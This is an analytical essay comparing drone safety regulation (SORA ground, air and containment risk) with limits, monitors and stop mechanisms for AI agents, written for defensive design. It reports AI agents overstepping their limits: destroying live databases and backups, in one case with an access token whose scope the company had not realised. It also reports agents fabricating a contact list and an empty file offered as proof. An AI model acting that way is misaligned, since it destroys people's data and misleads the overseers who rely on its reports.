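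A customer service agent that can open only the accounts of people who wrote in that day is like a drone over farmland, because few people are exposed if control is lost. The company needs to enforce that limit outside the model. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) describes tool fencing, in which the tool itself rejects any request outside set bounds, whatever the model outputs. An instruction in the agent's prompt deserves less credit, because the agent may ignore it just when the limit matters.

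The other two terms are easiest to see with money. Suppose an agent that issues refunds goes wrong and starts paying people who are owed nothing. It makes 100 payments an hour, averaging $50. Staff notice after two hours and stop it, and the company recovers 80% of the money. The loss is:

100 payments per hour × 2 hours × $50 × 0.2 = $2,000

A limit of 10 payments an hour would reduce the loss tenfold, to $200, which is worth one point on SORA's scale. Holding every payment for three hours would prevent the loss if staff also cancelled the waiting payments when they stopped the agent. A company can take most of these figures from its own records, so it would have a numerical basis for subtracting points.

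Safin and Balta describe a similar delay, which they call write staging. The agent writes to a draft, and the official record does not change until someone or something approves the draft. They treat reversibility as a property of the action, separate from who authorises it. For example, a manager's approval does not make a payment easier to recover.

The counterpart of a controlled ground area is a test environment that holds only copied data and has no connection to anything outside it. Restricting access further would not make the agent safer, because it can already reach nothing real. But someone has to make sure that the environment is isolated. The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one and destroyed a database. Backups restored only part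 of the data.

### A file, an email and a market order

A backup limits the harm from a deletion only if it is stored where the deletion can't reach it. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the same command to the company's cloud provider also erased the backups, and that the outage lasted 30 hours. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, the agent had found an access token, the company had not realised what the token allowed, and the data was eventually recovered. The article warns that some details come from the chatbot's own account.

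Under EASA's rule about single failures, those backups would have earned no points, because one command destroyed both the data and its protection. A backup deserves credit only if the agent cannot reach it and staff have practised restoring from it. Even with a good backup, the company loses the work done after the last copy and has to operate without the file until staff restore it. Backing up confidential data may also create a new danger, because the data can leak from the second copy too.

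A confidential email is much harder to undo. Safin and Balta classify sending email as reversible in an example where an agent at a public body forwards incoming documents to the responsible department. That is reasonable there, because a colleague who receives the wrong document can pass it on. But if an agent emails a patient's diagnosis to a stranger, nobody can make the stranger forget it. Whether an email is reversible therefore depends on its content and recipient, and a company that graded only the tool would misjudge one of the two cases.

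Holding outgoing email for ten minutes helps only if a person or a program examines it during that time. Reducing exposure is more dependable. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends letting agents work with placeholders instead of real data. A separate program inserts each real value only after checking that the agent may output it. This resembles sheltering, because the secret is in the area where the agent works but the agent cannot touch it. Telling the agent to be discreet is a poor substitute. In tests cited in the report, agents with explicit privacy instructions still leaked private information in roughly 40% of cases when summarising meetings between several parties.

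The market order falls between the other two. A market order buys or sells at the best available price, and it usually goes through too quickly to cancel. Suppose an agent should buy 1,000 shares at $20 but orders 10,000. The company can reverse the mistake by selling the extra 9,000, but if the price has fallen by 3% in the meantime, it still loses $5,400.

Limits on size work well here. A cap of $25,000 per order would have blocked the purchase, and the largest mistake it would have allowed, 250 extra shares, would have cost $150 after the same fall in price. The cap is less reliable if the agent can bet on falling prices by selling borrowed shares, because the price of buying them back has no upper limit. Delay works poorly for trading because the price may move while the order waits, so a company could reasonably require a delay for emails and forbid one for trades.

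### Errors that copy, spread or stay hidden

One objection to the whole comparison is that a crash happens once, in one place. The area struck stops growing when the drone stops sliding, so JARUS can list it in a table. An agent's mistake may continue for weeks before anyone notices, many copies of the agent may make it at once, and other people or agents may pass it on after the first agent has stopped. SORA doesn't address this, because JARUS excluded slow harms from the start.

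Reid and colleagues describe a small example from mid-2025, when AI agents in a public experiment called the AI Village were organising an event together. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to find the list, created an empty, suitably named file, which the other agents then treated as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, even though humans repeatedly told them there was no such list. No limit on spending or volume would have prevented this, because the damage came from creating one empty file, which anyone could have deleted.

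The objection is right about hourly limits. If nobody notices the faulty refund agent for three weeks, a limit of 10 payments an hour still allows 5,040 payments and a loss of about $50,000. A limit on the total works better. If the agent must stop after 50 payments until someone renews its permission, it can lose at most $500 at the same recovery rate, however long the fault stays hidden. This protection disappears if the person renewing the permission does not check the payments.

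Copies of an agent need a shared limit for the same reason. Two hundred refund agents, each allowed 50 payments, could together lose $100,000. Reid and colleagues recommend platform-wide limits on how many subordinate agents run at once, how often they call other software and how much computing power they use.

A delay prevents harm only from errors that are found before it ends. A three-hour hold stops a wrong refund that staff notice after two hours, but not a slightly wrong tax rate that an accountant finds at the end of the year. A second model that checks the work during the delay helps less than one might expect. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Backups also have a time limit. If a company keeps them for 30 days and an agent began corrupting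 records five weeks ago, every backup contains corrupted records.

Neither kind of limit can contain an error that others have already copied. A single wrong figure in a shared spreadsheet is within any volume limit but can end up in a hundred reports. At that stage, it helps to organise a recall, in which the company traces where the figure went and corrects each copy.

Drone regulators give this kind of response little weight. According to EASA's *SORA v2.0 to v2.5* (2023), the earlier version of SORA counted an emergency response plan as a mitigation, but JARUS moved it to the general safety objectives in version 2.5. That makes sense for drones, which have usually done their damage by the time anyone responds to a crash. When an agent's error is spreading, much of the damage may still be preventable. A company could test its recall as it would test a monitor, by planting harmless false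 entries and counting how many its staff remove before anyone uses them. If they removed 90%, a scheme for agents would have reason to count recall as a mitigation.

Some harms from AI agents have no equivalent of a drone's parachute. A company can replace a leaked password, but it cannot make a leaked diagnosis secret again. It also cannot recall a dangerous design once strangers have copied it, or a wrong dose once a patient has taken it. Money may be recoverable for only a few hours.

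For harms like these, the third term of the formula stays close to 1, as it does for a falling drone with nothing to soften the impact. Limits on volume still matter if an agent handles thousands of diagnoses, but they don't protect the one patient whose diagnosis it sends to the wrong person. The company can either keep the information or the action out of the agent's reach, or show that the agent goes wrong rarely enough to be trusted with it.

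## Detect and avoid: replacing the pilot's eyes

The measures in the previous section limit harm after a drone has failed. But a drone that works perfectly can still fly into a helicopter that its operator didn't know was there. SORA has two kinds of measures to prevent this. Strategic measures, which the operator takes before take-off, make encounters with crewed aircraft rare. Tactical measures handle an encounter once it begins.

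### Making encounters rare

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *Annex C*, divides strategic measures into two groups. An operator can take some alone, such as flying only over a remote valley, or only after dark, when fewer private pilots are in the air. The others depend on rules that everyone in the airspace follows. In a transponder mandatory zone, for example, aircraft must normally carry a device that reports their altitude by radio, so the drone should not meet an aircraft that gives no signal.

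The most reliable measure is to keep crewed aircraft and drones completely apart, for instance by landing the drone before anyone else enters the area. This makes encounters so unlikely that the flight falls into air risk class a and needs no detect and avoid system. But the CAA does not think this can work on a large scale, and wants drones to share the sky with other traffic. In class b, it expects a detect and avoid system plus at least one further layer of protection, such as a service that warns the remote pilot of nearby aircraft. In class c, the system may be the only replacement for a pilot's eyes, and the operator should expect to use it routinely.

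### Five functions and a time limit

JARUS's *Annex D Tactical Mitigation Collision Risk Assessment* (2019) divides detect and avoid into five functions: the system detects the other aircraft, a person or machine decides what to do, a command reaches the drone, the drone executes it, and fresh information keeps arriving so that the pilot can correct the manoeuvre. The annex predates SORA 2.5, but that version left the air risk assessment largely unchanged, according to the trade site EU Drone Port.

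| Function | Class b | Class c |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | About 50% of aircraft | About 90% of aircraft |
| Decide | Written criteria for when to avoid traffic | The same, plus evidence that the pilot can decide within 5 seconds of a warning |
| Command | Drone responds within 5 seconds | Drone responds within 3 seconds |
| Execute | Descend in under a minute to treetop or rooftop height, or to 60 feet (18 metres) | Climb, descend or turn; suggested minimum speed of 50 knots and turn rate of 3 degrees per second |
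| Feedback | Updates every 5 seconds, up to 10 seconds late, for traffic 3 nautical miles away | Updates at least every 3 seconds |

Class a has no requirements. In class d, the whole system must meet a technical standard from an aviation industry standards body, or a similar one.

The functions share one time limit. Suppose a small aeroplane 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) away is flying at 120 knots towards a drone hovering in Class B airspace. It will arrive in 90 seconds. The position on the drone pilot's screen may be 15 seconds old, the command may take 5 seconds to arrive, and the descent may take 60. That leaves the drone's pilot 10 seconds to decide. At 150 knots, the aeroplane would arrive after 72 seconds, and the drone would still be descending even if its pilot had reacted instantly.

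JARUS therefore requires the operator to detect traffic within a space defined by the time needed to avoid it, regardless of the sensor's range. The percentages in the table refer to aircraft inside that space. An aircraft that the operator detects too late counts as a miss.

### What a risk ratio allows

Behind the table is a stricter requirement, which takes precedence if the two conflict. It is a limit on the risk ratio:

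risk ratio = chance of a collision with the system ÷ chance of a collision without it

The ratio may be at most 0.66 in class b, 0.33 in class c and 0.1 in class d. If 100 encounters in class c airspace would all end in a collision if nobody reacted, a system that just meets the limit would still allow 33 of those collisions. If it detects 90 of the aircraft, the 10 it misses count toward the 33, so it can fail to avoid at most 23 of those it detects, or about a quarter.

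In class b, the same calculation allows 66 collisions out of 100. The limit can be this loose because the ratio applies only to the risk that remains after strategic measures. Where the target is one collision per 10 million flight hours, a drone with a ratio of 0.66 meets it only if it would be on a collision course less than once in 6.6 million hours. Nearly all of the safety comes from the empty sky, and the detection system removes a third of the small remaining risk. Only class d requires the tenfold reduction that earns a point for a parachute.

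JARUS also limits how often the system may stop working: less than once per 100 flight hours in class b, once per 1,000 in class c and once per 100,000 in class d. It assumes ordinary commercial products meet the class b limit and asks for no calculation for that class. The required level of assurance also rises, from low in class b to high in class d.

### What each sensor misses

GAO interviewed drone companies, pilots' associations, manufacturers and researchers about the available sensors.

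| Technology | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ADS-B In | Gives position and speed from miles away | Misses aircraft that do not broadcast; hills block the signal |
| Cameras | Can cover all directions; need no signal | Confuse birds with aircraft; clouds interfere |
| Acoustic sensors | Recognise types of aircraft by sound | Pick up wind and road traffic |
| Ground radar | Works day and night; needs no signal | Often short range; hard to move |

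Drone companies told GAO that ADS-B In is the most effective of these for finding aircraft that broadcast. But it depends on GPS, which an attacker can jam or spoof, and some military and police aircraft may lawfully fly without broadcasting. US transport officials concluded that ADS-B alone is not a reliable way for drones to detect and avoid traffic, even though most BVLOS waivers rely on it.

Pilots' associations want every drone to carry a second sensor for detecting aircraft that do not broadcast. This would also help if an aircraft's transmitter failed. One drone company objected that extra equipment makes a drone heavier and so more dangerous in a collision. The right combination of sensors also depends on where the drone flies. JARUS points out that many gliders carry a position beacon called FLARM, which a drone equipped only to detect airliners' transponders would miss.

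A receiver can't detect an object that sends no signal. In October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones struck a crane in Tolleson, Arizona, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency for transport accidents, opened an investigation. Whatever the cause, the accident exposes a gap in the scheme described above. SORA's air risk classes and the percentages in Annex D cover only encounters with crewed aircraft, so a drone could meet every requirement in the table and still hit a crane. A map doesn't solve the problem, because a crane can go up after the route survey.

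The NTSB told GAO that it had opened 37 drone investigations in the United States between 2006 and October 2024, before the crane accident, and that five of them concerned collisions with crewed aircraft. These figures show how rarely the agency investigated such collisions, but calculating a collision rate would require the number of hours flown.

### Drones that can listen but not speak

Even when a drone detects every nearby aircraft, the pilots of those aircraft usually can't see it. The FAA generally prohibits small drones from transmitting on ADS-B, because so many of them could overload the frequencies that crewed aircraft depend on. Drones do broadcast an identification signal called Remote ID over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, but it is meant to help the police find an operator. One study described to GAO found that some transmitters that meet the FAA's standard have only a fraction of the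 range of others.

The FAA wants all aircraft to share their positions electronically, which would require a new technology for two-way communication between drones and other aircraft. GAO found that the agency had not worked out who would develop it or by when. The agency's detect-and-avoid plan covers 2024 to 2030 but lists no milestones after 2026. Officials said they had limited resources and had put them into waivers and the BVLOS rule. GAO recommended that the FAA assign responsibilities, estimate costs and set technical milestones, and the Department of Transportation agreed.

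### Why eyesight gets an exemption

JARUS accepts a pilot's eyesight as a tactical measure in every air risk class, including class d. A drone within the pilot's sight does not have to meet any of the table's requirements. The operator must write down how the crew will look for traffic and when it will give way, but nobody has to show that the crew would notice 50% or 90% of aircraft.

Eyesight performs rather poorly by the standards set for machines. JARUS assumes that an observer cannot detect traffic more than about 2 nautical miles away. An aeroplane at 120 knots covers that distance in a minute. When a separate observer watches for traffic, JARUS allows up to 15 seconds for the warning to reach the pilot. A drone that then took a minute to descend, as class b permits, would not get out of the way in time. JARUS does tell operators to adjust their procedures to the limited range.

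The exemption exists partly because international rules required pilots to "see and avoid" other aircraft long before small drones existed, and aviation authorities generally accept that a pilot watching from the ground satisfies those rules. JARUS also took its collision targets from crewed aviation, so where pilots rely on looking out for other aircraft, the target already reflects how well they do it. Human observers can notice a crane, a kite or a paraglider too, without a system designed to detect them.

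These are good reasons to allow flight within sight, but weaker reasons to exempt it from testing, especially in class d, where a machine has to prevent nine collisions out of ten and nobody checks whether an observer would. Authorities can require more than eyesight where they think the risk calls for it, and in busy airspace they probably should.

AI companies could easily copy this mistake by treating human review as sufficient for any task while demanding measured results from automatic monitors. A tired employee who approves 300 agent actions in an afternoon may catch fewer dangerous ones than a mediocre monitor. Hiding known dangerous actions among ordinary ones, the test suggested earlier for monitors, works just as well for human reviewers.

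### Who has to give way

Under current US rules, small drones yield to all other aircraft. FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), the notice that reopened the comment period on the proposed Part 108, explains that the rule would give drones the right of way over crewed aircraft, with four exceptions. A drone would still yield to an aircraft that broadcasts its position, to one taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, and to any crewed aircraft over the most densely populated areas (Category 5) or in the controlled airspace around busier airports. A private pilot flying low over farmland without a transmitter would therefore have to give way to a delivery drone.

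More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposed rule mentioned the right of way. Drone operators can easily avoid an aircraft that broadcasts its position, but they need an extra sensor to find one that doesn't. Some commenters called these sensors prohibitively expensive and said that nobody had adequately proved that they improve safety. Many supported wider use of position broadcasts, and some thought the only workable protection against collisions was to make them compulsory at low altitude. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B transmitters below 500 feet (about 150 metres), where much of this traffic flies, but rejected the idea because of the cost to pilots.

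Private pilots answer that they cannot give way to drones they cannot see. The US Hang Gliding and Paragliding Association wrote in a 2022 letter to the FAA, cited by GAO, that drones are hard to spot and can fly much faster than its members. Gliders and ultralights without an electrical system cannot carry standard transmitters. Some pilots also worry that the authorities would use ADS-B broadcasts to enforce noise rules, although federal law bars the FAA from opening a non-criminal investigation based only on that data. A smaller group of commenters argued that drone companies, as the newcomers, should bear more of the cost of sharing the airspace.

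When the FAA's advisory committee recommended a similar rule in 2022, the agency objected that low-flying aircraft without transmitters, and police or military aircraft with their broadcasts off, might not be able to give way. The FAA's own proposal seems to have the same weakness wherever none of the exceptions applies. If a paraglider without a beacon meets a drone that has only an ADS-B receiver, the paraglider must yield but probably can't see the drone in time, and the drone can't detect the paraglider. The rule would determine who was at fault in a collision but wouldn't give either of them a way to prevent it.

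The FAA's answer, a cheap portable beacon that would let any pilot keep the right of way, is promising but not ready. An earlier FAA standard for a simplified beacon led to no products, partly because of development costs. In 2024 tests of portable ADS-B devices, the mounting point, the device's orientation and the aircraft's structure each weakened the signal, and the losses could multiply. In January 2026 the FAA asked whether existing devices can warn the pilot of a malfunction. A pilot who got no warning of a failed beacon would lose the right of way without knowing it.

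Drone operators have the better argument about beacons, since a cheap transmitter would protect a glider from other aircraft as well as from drones. But pilots are more persuasive about who should yield. Until the beacons exist and work, whoever can detect the other aircraft should have to give way. Where neither can, the drone operator should act before take-off to make encounters less likely.

### An agent among other people's work

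For an AI agent, the equivalent of other air traffic is anyone its instructions don't mention whose work or interests it might disturb, such as colleagues, customers, strangers or other agents. A task such as "shorten this document" rarely lists them, just as a drone's delivery address doesn't list the helicopters along the route.

Suppose a company gives an agent that task while a colleague is correcting prices on page 12. The agent reads the document, works for two minutes, and saves a complete new version. Everything the colleague typed in those two minutes disappears. The agent has done what it was told, and a test of its writing would reveal no failure.

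Strategic measures would make this collision unlikely. The company could run the agent at night or assign it pages that nobody else is editing. For the encounters that remain, each of SORA's five functions has a fairly direct counterpart:

- **Detect:** The editing program shows who has the document open, much as ADS-B shows nearby aircraft.
- **Decide:** A rule written beforehand tells the agent when to give way, for example if someone has changed the paragraph in the past ten minutes.
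- **Command:** The decision has to reach the editing program before it saves the agent's changes.
- **Execute:** The agent puts its changes in a separate draft. This resembles a drone's descent to treetop height, because nobody else is working there.
- **Feedback:** The program checks, at the moment of saving, whether the document has changed since the agent read it, and rejects the new version if it has.

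The last check is the most valuable. It works even if the agent has forgotten about the colleague, and many databases already do something similar. A company could also measure the risk ratio, for example by staging 100 edits in which a colleague is typing in the same place. If the agent destroyed the colleague's work 60 times without these measures and 6 times with them, the ratio would be 0.1, good enough for class d.

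But that ratio would cover only people the program can show. Another colleague might be correcting a downloaded copy on a train, like a glider without a transmitter. A third might not be editing but have promised a client that clause 8 would stay as it is. That promise is more like the crane, since it isn't traffic and no list of active users would include it.

The comparison with drones begins to fail here because nobody can count all the interests that a document affects. JARUS can require an operator to detect 90% of aircraft because the aircraft in a given space are, in principle, countable. Without a similar total, a company can't calculate the percentage of affected interests that its agent notices. It could plant some, such as a note in another file that clause 8 must not change, and measure how many of those the agent notices. A high score would be encouraging only for the kinds of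 interest that someone thought to plant.

### A website with no posted rules

Many websites publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that automated programs should leave alone. If a site has no such file, programs that collect web pages conventionally assume they may visit everything. The proposed Part 108 is similar in that whoever sends no signal loses priority.

An agent comparing prices for a customer may reach the website of a small furniture shop that has no robots.txt file. The owner may never have heard of the file. A pilot who decides against a transmitter at least knows that other aircraft exist, but the shop's owner may not know that agents visit the site. It would be unfair to treat the missing file as consent to anything.

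The agent also has much less excuse than a drone for missing a silent party. A second sensor adds expense and weight to a drone, but an agent that can compare sofas can already read the shop's terms of use, even though the owner wrote them for people. It can notice that pages load more slowly as it requests more of them, which may mean it is getting in other customers' way. It can give way by slowing down, requesting fewer pages or asking its user whether to continue.

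An agent can give way without leaving the site. The shop put its prices online for customers to read, and an agent that reads three pages for one customer does roughly what the customer would have done. The owner probably never considered an agent that copies all 10,000 pages, or one that reserves the last six chairs while its user decides. A reasonable rule is that if the owner has said nothing, an agent may do what an ordinary visitor would do, but needs a sign of permission to do more.

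### Who should be visible to whom

The company that runs an agent should have the first responsibility for making the agent visible, because it adds the traffic and can easily announce it. The FAA keeps small drones off ADS-B because their signals could crowd out those of crewed aircraft. Identifying agents doesn't cause that kind of crowding. A web request can carry a line that identifies the agent and its operator, and an editing program can show an agent's name beside its cursor.

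Being visible has drawbacks. A website might block agents that identify themselves, or show them higher prices, so honest operators could do worse than those who disguise their agents as people. Users may also want privacy, as pilots do. The FAA asked whether its alternative beacons could keep pilots anonymous, and agents could use a similar compromise by naming the operator but not the user. Disguised agents are a harder problem, because websites can't reward operators for being honest without a way to detect the dishonest ones.

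People who signal their presence or wishes should get stronger protection, but everyone else should still get ordinary protection. How hard an agent must look for people who don't signal can depend on the stakes. The proposed Part 108 would require drones to detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting their position only over Category 5 areas and in the airspace around busier airports. Similarly, an agent that reformats meeting notes might rely on the list of people who have the file open, while one that changes patients' records should search for anyone else who depends on those records.

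Two agents editing the same document also need a rule for which one gives way. Without one, they might both give way and never finish, or both continue and keep undoing each other's edits. Drone companies in North Texas face a similar problem and coordinate their flights through shared traffic management services. According to GAO, the FAA learned from the project that the industry can run much of such a system itself, after the companies committed to a common technical standard. Agents could likewise reserve a section of a document before editing it, with the first reservation taking priority. A person who starts typing in that section should still take priority over both agents.

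## Containment: keeping a failure inside the approved area

The suburban drone's risk scores cover only the area where its operator plans to fly. The ground risk class is based on the people under and just beside the route, and the air risk class is based on the airspace along it. If the drone leaves that area, it may come down among people neither score includes. Containment means the technical and operational measures that keep a failing drone inside the approved volume and its buffer.

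### The zones and the crew's duties

SORA surrounds every flight with nested zones, and the crew's duties change at each boundary.

The flight geography is the space the drone uses in normal operation, where the crew follows its standard procedures. The contingency volume surrounds it, and together they make up the operational volume. A drone that strays into the contingency volume is in what EASA calls an abnormal situation, meaning that nobody is in immediate danger but the flight cannot go on as planned. The crew must carry out a contingency procedure, such as steering the drone back or landing it early. The same applies to a manageable fault inside the flight geography, such as a weakening motor.

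The ground risk buffer is a strip of ground around the operational volume where a drone that has left the volume should come down. The crew must switch to emergency procedures as soon as the drone reaches the edge of the volume. The most drastic is flight termination, ending the flight at once, for example by stopping the motors. The crew may do this earlier if it sees a failure that no contingency procedure can fix, such as a complete loss of propulsion.

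The adjacent area begins where the buffer ends. No operator may plan a flight there, and a drone normally reaches it only if the attempt to end the flight has failed too.

Crews use contingency procedures to keep control of an operation, and emergency procedures to recover control or limit the damage once they have lost it. EASA counts any unplanned termination as a loss of control, even if the drone drops into an empty field inside the operational volume. An operator therefore cannot routinely terminate awkward flights and still claim to have kept control of them.

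Suppose the suburban drone's operational volume is 120 metres high. Under EASA's basic rule, the buffer must be at least as wide as the volume is high, so at least 120 metres. At 30 metres per second, the drone would cross a 120-metre buffer in four seconds.

The drone's parachute means the operator needs a wider buffer. A drone descending by parachute at 5 metres per second from 120 metres stays in the air for 24 seconds, and a wind of 8 metres per second carries it 192 metres. EASA tells operators to allow for this drift. The wider buffer might take in a denser neighbourhood and raise the ground risk class, which would cancel some of the credit given for the parachute. The operator could avoid that by shrinking the operational volume instead.

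The adjacent area extends as far from the operational volume as the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, but never less than 5 km or more than 35 km. For the suburban drone, that is:

30 metres per second × 180 seconds = 5,400 metres, or 5.4 km

### What each level of containment requires

SORA has three levels of containment. Annex E sets out what each one requires, here in EASA's version:

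| Requirement | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on leaving the operational volume | Once per 1,000 flight hours | Once per 1,000 flight hours | Once per 10,000 flight hours |
| Response to leaving it | End the flight immediately | Same | Same |
| Width of the buffer | Usually at least the height of the volume | Must also allow for likely failures, weather, delays and the drone's behaviour during termination | Same as medium |
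| Limit on leaving the buffer | None | No single failure may cause it | Same as medium |
| Proof | Declaration, after the designer and operator have run basic checks | Supporting evidence, such as flight tests | EASA verifies the design; the national authority checks the rest |

A designer who cannot calculate the rates in the first row can instead follow a rule about single failures. At the low and medium levels, no failure that a drone is likely to suffer during its working life may take it out of the operational volume. At the high level, the rule also covers failures that are unlikely in any one drone but would probably occur several times across all drones of that type.

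Britain sets the same limits but is stricter about proof. Under *COR*, the UK CAA's list of containment requirements, applicants must submit evidence for the authority to assess even at the low level.

The biggest difference between low and medium containment is whether something independent of the flight computer can stop the drone. At the low level, the computer that flies the drone may also be the only thing that can end the flight. If it freezes, the drone may leave the volume and fail to respond to the command to stop. From the medium level upwards, no single failure may carry the drone beyond the buffer, so something other than that computer has to be able to stop it. EASA suggests an independent flight termination system, a second flight control system that brings the drone down, or a tether. The UK CAA also accepts a monitor that triggers when a critical function such as navigation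 fails.

When EASA consulted on its rules for termination systems, an industry group asked whether "independent" meant a plug-in device or any design that no single failure could defeat. EASA dropped the wording but kept its requirements for segregating the system, and noted that designers could comply in other ways. The UK CAA warns that causes outside the drone can also invalidate a claim of independence. Two systems that share no parts may still fail together if lightning strikes the drone or ice covers it.

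Traficom's *Alternative Means of Compliance*, a document from the Finnish transport authority, estimates how much an independent backup is worth. It concerns the older SORA 2.0, which had only basic and enhanced containment. For basic containment, the authority assumes up to ten possible faults, each occurring once per 10,000 hours, so the drone leaves its volume about once per 1,000 hours. The buffer catches 90% of these cases, which leaves one escape per 10,000 hours. With enhanced containment, the drone leaves the volume only once per 10,000 hours, and an ordinary commercial backup then fails one time in a hundred:

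1/10,000 per hour × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000 per hour

The multiplication is valid only if the fault that sends the drone out does not also make the backup more likely to fail.

### Less proof, stronger containment

The level an operator needs depends on the SAIL, the size of the drone and the people in the adjacent area. The table below applies to drones up to 3 metres across and slower than 35 metres per second, where roofs protect most people. Densities are average numbers of people per square kilometre in the adjacent area, and crowds are outdoor gatherings within 1 km of the operational volume.

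| SAIL | Density under 5,000, crowds under 40,000 | Density under 50,000, crowds under 40,000 | Any density, crowds up to 400,000 | Any density, crowds over 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I–II | Low | Medium | High | Not allowed |
| III | Low | Low | Medium | Not allowed |
| IV | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| V–VI | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The less an operator has proved about staying in control of its drone, the stronger the containment must be. A SAIL II operation may lose control ten times as often as a SAIL III operation, so its containment has to stop a larger share of the failures. In much of the table, moving up one SAIL lowers the required containment by one level. Beside a city with 30,000 people per square kilometre, an operator could fly at SAIL II with medium containment or at SAIL III with low containment. The first option requires an independent way to stop the drone, and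 the second requires the operator to prove more about its procedures, maintenance and crew.

JARUS works through a case that matches the suburban drone. The aircraft is 2.5 metres across, the operation is SAIL III, and the surrounding area is mostly countryside and suburbs with 1,000 to 4,000 people per square kilometre. Low containment is enough, but the operator has to record two limits, an average density of no more than 50,000 people per square kilometre in the adjacent area and no crowd above 40,000 within 1 km, and check for scheduled events before flying. If 60,000 people come to an open-air concert nearby, the operator needs medium containment or another date.

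These limits come with the easier grade that the parachute and roofs made possible. At SAIL V, low containment would have been enough beside a crowd of any size. A bigger drone would also face stricter limits. At SAIL III, an 8-metre drone next to the same suburb would need medium containment, and SORA would not allow a 20-metre drone there.

A crowd has to be very large to change the average density much, so the crowd threshold is less generous than it may seem. Traficom calculated that a Zürich street parade of 200,000 people, together with 30,000 at a shopping centre, would raise the density within 1 km of a drone operation from about 4,900 to 49,700. A stadium crowd of 30,000 in an already dense district would raise it only from about 9,000 to 15,900.

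### Are the assumed failure rates too high?

Dutch drone operators think the containment rules are far too pessimistic about drones. *Probability of a UAS Flyaway* (Franken, Metz and Zuidhof, 2025), a paper for their trade association, describes JARUS's assumptions for low containment. JARUS assumes that a drone leaves its volume once per 1,000 hours and that termination then fails one time in ten, which gives one fly-away per 10,000 hours. The 41 operators that sent in data reported one fly-away in 1,411,183 hours, or about 0.7 per million hours. (The paper gives 1.4 per million, apparently through an arithmetic slip.) Figures from the manufacturer DJI for its commercial drones average 1.75 departures from the volume per 100,000 hours, far below the assumed 100.

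Both the operators and DJI benefit from low figures, and the association estimated its members' hours from the number of flights. But under-reporting would have to be extreme to explain the gap: at the assumed rate, the operators would have had about 141 fly-aways and left out 140 of them. It seems more likely that JARUS's rate is an upper limit for the least reliable drones that qualify, while the data describe trained professionals with mostly good equipment. That would justify less containment for operators who can document such a record, but not the association's proposal to reduce it for everyone in the specific category.

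Franken and colleagues also argue that a termination system can make a drone more dangerous, because the system is more likely to trigger by mistake than the drone is to fly away. They give no rate for accidental triggering, but the argument is sound in principle. If a system misfired once per 100,000 hours and prevented one fly-away per million hours, it would cause ten crashes for each fly-away it prevented. Most of those crashes would happen on ground the operator had already assessed for risk, so accepting them could be reasonable if the drone flies beside a packed stadium, but not if it flies beside farmland.

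### Zones for a refund agent

The zones carry over to AI agents quite easily. Take the agent from the discussion of ground risk that issues refunds to customers:

| Drone zone | Counterpart for the agent | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Flight geography | Refunds of up to $100 on orders from the past 30 days | The agent works unaided |
| Contingency volume | Refunds of $100 to $300, or older orders | The agent stops and asks |
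| Edge of the operational volume | Any attempt to pay more than $300, or to pay an account other than the customer's | The payment system refuses and cuts off the agent's access |
| Ground risk buffer | Payments already under way when access ends | Staff hold and check them |
| Adjacent area | Other systems and accounts the agent might reach | No permitted task takes place here |

The size of the buffer depends on the agent's speed, just as it depends on a drone's. If the agent sends two payments a second and the system takes 30 seconds to cut off its access, 60 payments may go out in the meantime. The company must be able to hold at least that many.

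The distinction between contingency and emergency procedures also applies to agents. Telling an agent to stop and ask when a refund exceeds $100 is a contingency procedure, because it works only if the agent follows instructions. Cutting off the agent's access is an emergency procedure, like terminating a drone's flight. A person or system outside the agent's control must do it, using an account whose settings the agent cannot change. An agent that can edit the file containing its own spending limit has low containment at best. A company should also look for any single cause that could defeat both the agent's limits and the stop mechanism, as lightning could on a drone. An employee lending the agent an administrator's password to save time could be such a cause.

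In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose a similar envelope for agents built on language models. The envelope sets the agent's level of autonomy, the tools it may use, the actions it may take, and how long it may run before a checkpoint. A separate layer compares the current situation with the conditions the agent is certified for. If they don't match, the layer restricts the plan or hands over to a human.

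Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check can do all this, because some of the necessary information becomes available only while the agent is working. In the earlier case where Claude mistook a live database for a test one, a reviewer who read the plan in advance might have approved it, but a check at the moment of deletion could have found that the database was live. Bensalem and colleagues only sketch their design, and leave open how to keep its guarantees valid when conditions change or several agents interact.

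The Dutch objection to termination systems also applies to agents. If a company cuts off an agent halfway through moving customer records between two databases, some records may end up in both and others in neither. The stop mechanism should therefore leave the work in a safe state, for example by undoing the unfinished transfer. The company should test that the mechanism does this before relying on it, and count how often it stops an agent that was doing nothing wrong.

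### A runaway with somewhere to go

SORA assumes that a drone flies away in a random direction and for a random time, so JARUS uses the average population density for the adjacent area, but the maximum for the area under the route and the buffer. The assumption isn't strictly true, since Traficom notes that a drone that has lost its data link may fly straight on, hover, climb or return home, and wind pushes a drone in a predictable direction. But averaging requires only that where the drone goes is unrelated to how much damage it could do there, as is the case when wind pushes it.

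Traficom's estimate for a drone operating just north of Las Vegas airport shows how much depends on this. The authority assumes one fly-away per 10,000 hours, a 25% chance that the drone heads for the airport, and 40 seconds (0.011 hours) in the paths of airliners. It multiplies these by the rate of close encounters there (10 per hour) and by the chances that an encounter becomes a near miss (10%), that a near miss becomes a collision (1%) and that a collision kills someone (10%):

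1/10,000 × 0.25 × 0.011 × 10 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.275 fatal collisions per billion flight hours

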